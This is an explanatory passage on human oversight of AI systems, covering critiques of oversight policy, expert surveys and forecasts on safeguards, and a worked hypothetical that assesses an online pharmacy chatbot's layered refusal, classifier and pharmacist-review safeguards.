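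Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that they share a basic flaw, because the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. Worse, the presence of a person can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who failed to correct it. Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. He would then let the public review and approve those justifications.

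Some scholars share Green's worry but are more hopeful about oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough information about the situation, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the right intentions. Johann Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should be built on distrust, with further checks on the overseers. Both positions are compatible with some people doing the job well, and so is the evidence. For example, experts on familiar tasks showed less automation bias than online workers.

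Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism by naming automation bias. The law no longer relies on human reviewers being automatically alert, and a provider that ignores the problem is in breach. But knowing about a weakness does not remove it, as the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the limits of the on-screen checks and still missed most of the hidden defects.

Green's strongest point is that an organisation should produce evidence that its reviewers catch errors before relying on them. Under Articles 14 and 26, it can assume that suitable people with suitable tools will catch errors until something goes wrong. A seeded test is a practical way to get this evidence, since it costs little compared with most compliance work and requires no change in the law.

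### What expert opinion can add

Expert surveys rarely rank the safeguards an organisation has to choose between. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asking 76 experts about 27 measures. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three help identify dangers, but an organisation still needs other safeguards to stop harmful outputs.

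Two other surveys used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who estimated the severity of harms over five years with and without practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Its ranking of risks shows where experts think effort matters, but not which safeguard to choose. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom only 20% took part, and those who did may be more worried than those who did not. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar consulted 24 US-based experts on legal and policy measures. None of these surveys appears to compare refusals directly with human review.

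Forecasts come closer to the numbers a safety case needs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3% if models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Because the experts assessed these measures together, a developer cannot attribute the whole reduction to its own refusals and classifiers.

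Knowing a subject also does not guarantee good forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of how much language models helped people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters' estimates of the wider risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. That may mean they had learned something, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong.

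Opinion is therefore most useful for quantities that nobody can test, such as how many people will attempt an attack. An organisation should check whether its verdict changes between the highest and lowest credible estimates. It should measure how often its reviewers catch harm instead of accepting opinion, because it can do so within weeks.

### A model assessment

A hypothetical online pharmacy has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and must never give dose advice that could seriously harm someone. The pharmacy expects 2,000 requests a year that the chatbot should refuse. Before testing the chatbot, it set a limit of two harmful answers a year, or 0.1% of those requests.

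If the model answers such a request, a classifier checks the answer. Unflagged answers go straight to the customer. Flagged ones wait for a pharmacist, but the software releases them after 15 minutes if nobody has opened them.

The pharmacy tells its insurer that its three independent safeguards miss 2%, 5% and 10% of harmful cases, so only one in 10,000 gets through.

| Evidence offered | Gap |
|---|---|
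| The model refused 490 of 500 harmful test requests | The test used one wording of each request, and the developer has updated the model since |
| The classifier caught 95% of harmful answers in its vendor's tests | Nobody tested the layers together, and the classifier may do worse on the answers this model gives |
| Pharmacists opened 90% of flagged answers within 15 minutes | The pharmacy counts every escalation as a catch, and has never run a seeded test |
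| Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.01% | Pharmacists see only what the classifier flags, so they cannot catch anything it misses |

The safeguards are not enough, even on the pharmacy's own figures. If the classifier flags 95% of the harmful answers and pharmacists recognise every one they open, they would stop 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the harmful answers the model gives. The rest amount to 0.29% of harmful requests, about six a year. Even if the model's true failure rate were about 1.1%, the low end of what 10 failures in 500 allows, three harmful answers a year would still reach customers.

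The result is far worse under less generous assumptions. If the classifier flags half of the harmful answers and pharmacists recognise 60% of those they open, about 29 harmful answers a year get through.

The pharmacy should first stop the software from releasing unopened answers. On the most generous assumptions, that would bring the rate down to exactly 0.1%, with no room for a pharmacist's mistake. The pharmacy should also have the chatbot pass questions about unusual doses to a pharmacist without trying to answer them. Customers would wait longer, and the pharmacy would need to check that its pharmacists could handle the extra questions.

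The pharmacy can start by running the ten harmful answers it has on file through the classifier. If the classifier misses five, the vendor's 95% figure cannot be right for this chatbot. After making its changes, the pharmacy should send at least 3,000 new requests, worded as customers word them, through the model and classifier together. Over the following month, it should also plant harmful answers in the pharmacists' queue. Both tests should include harmless questions, because a chatbot that refuses to explain an ordinary dose may leave a customer guessing how much to take.
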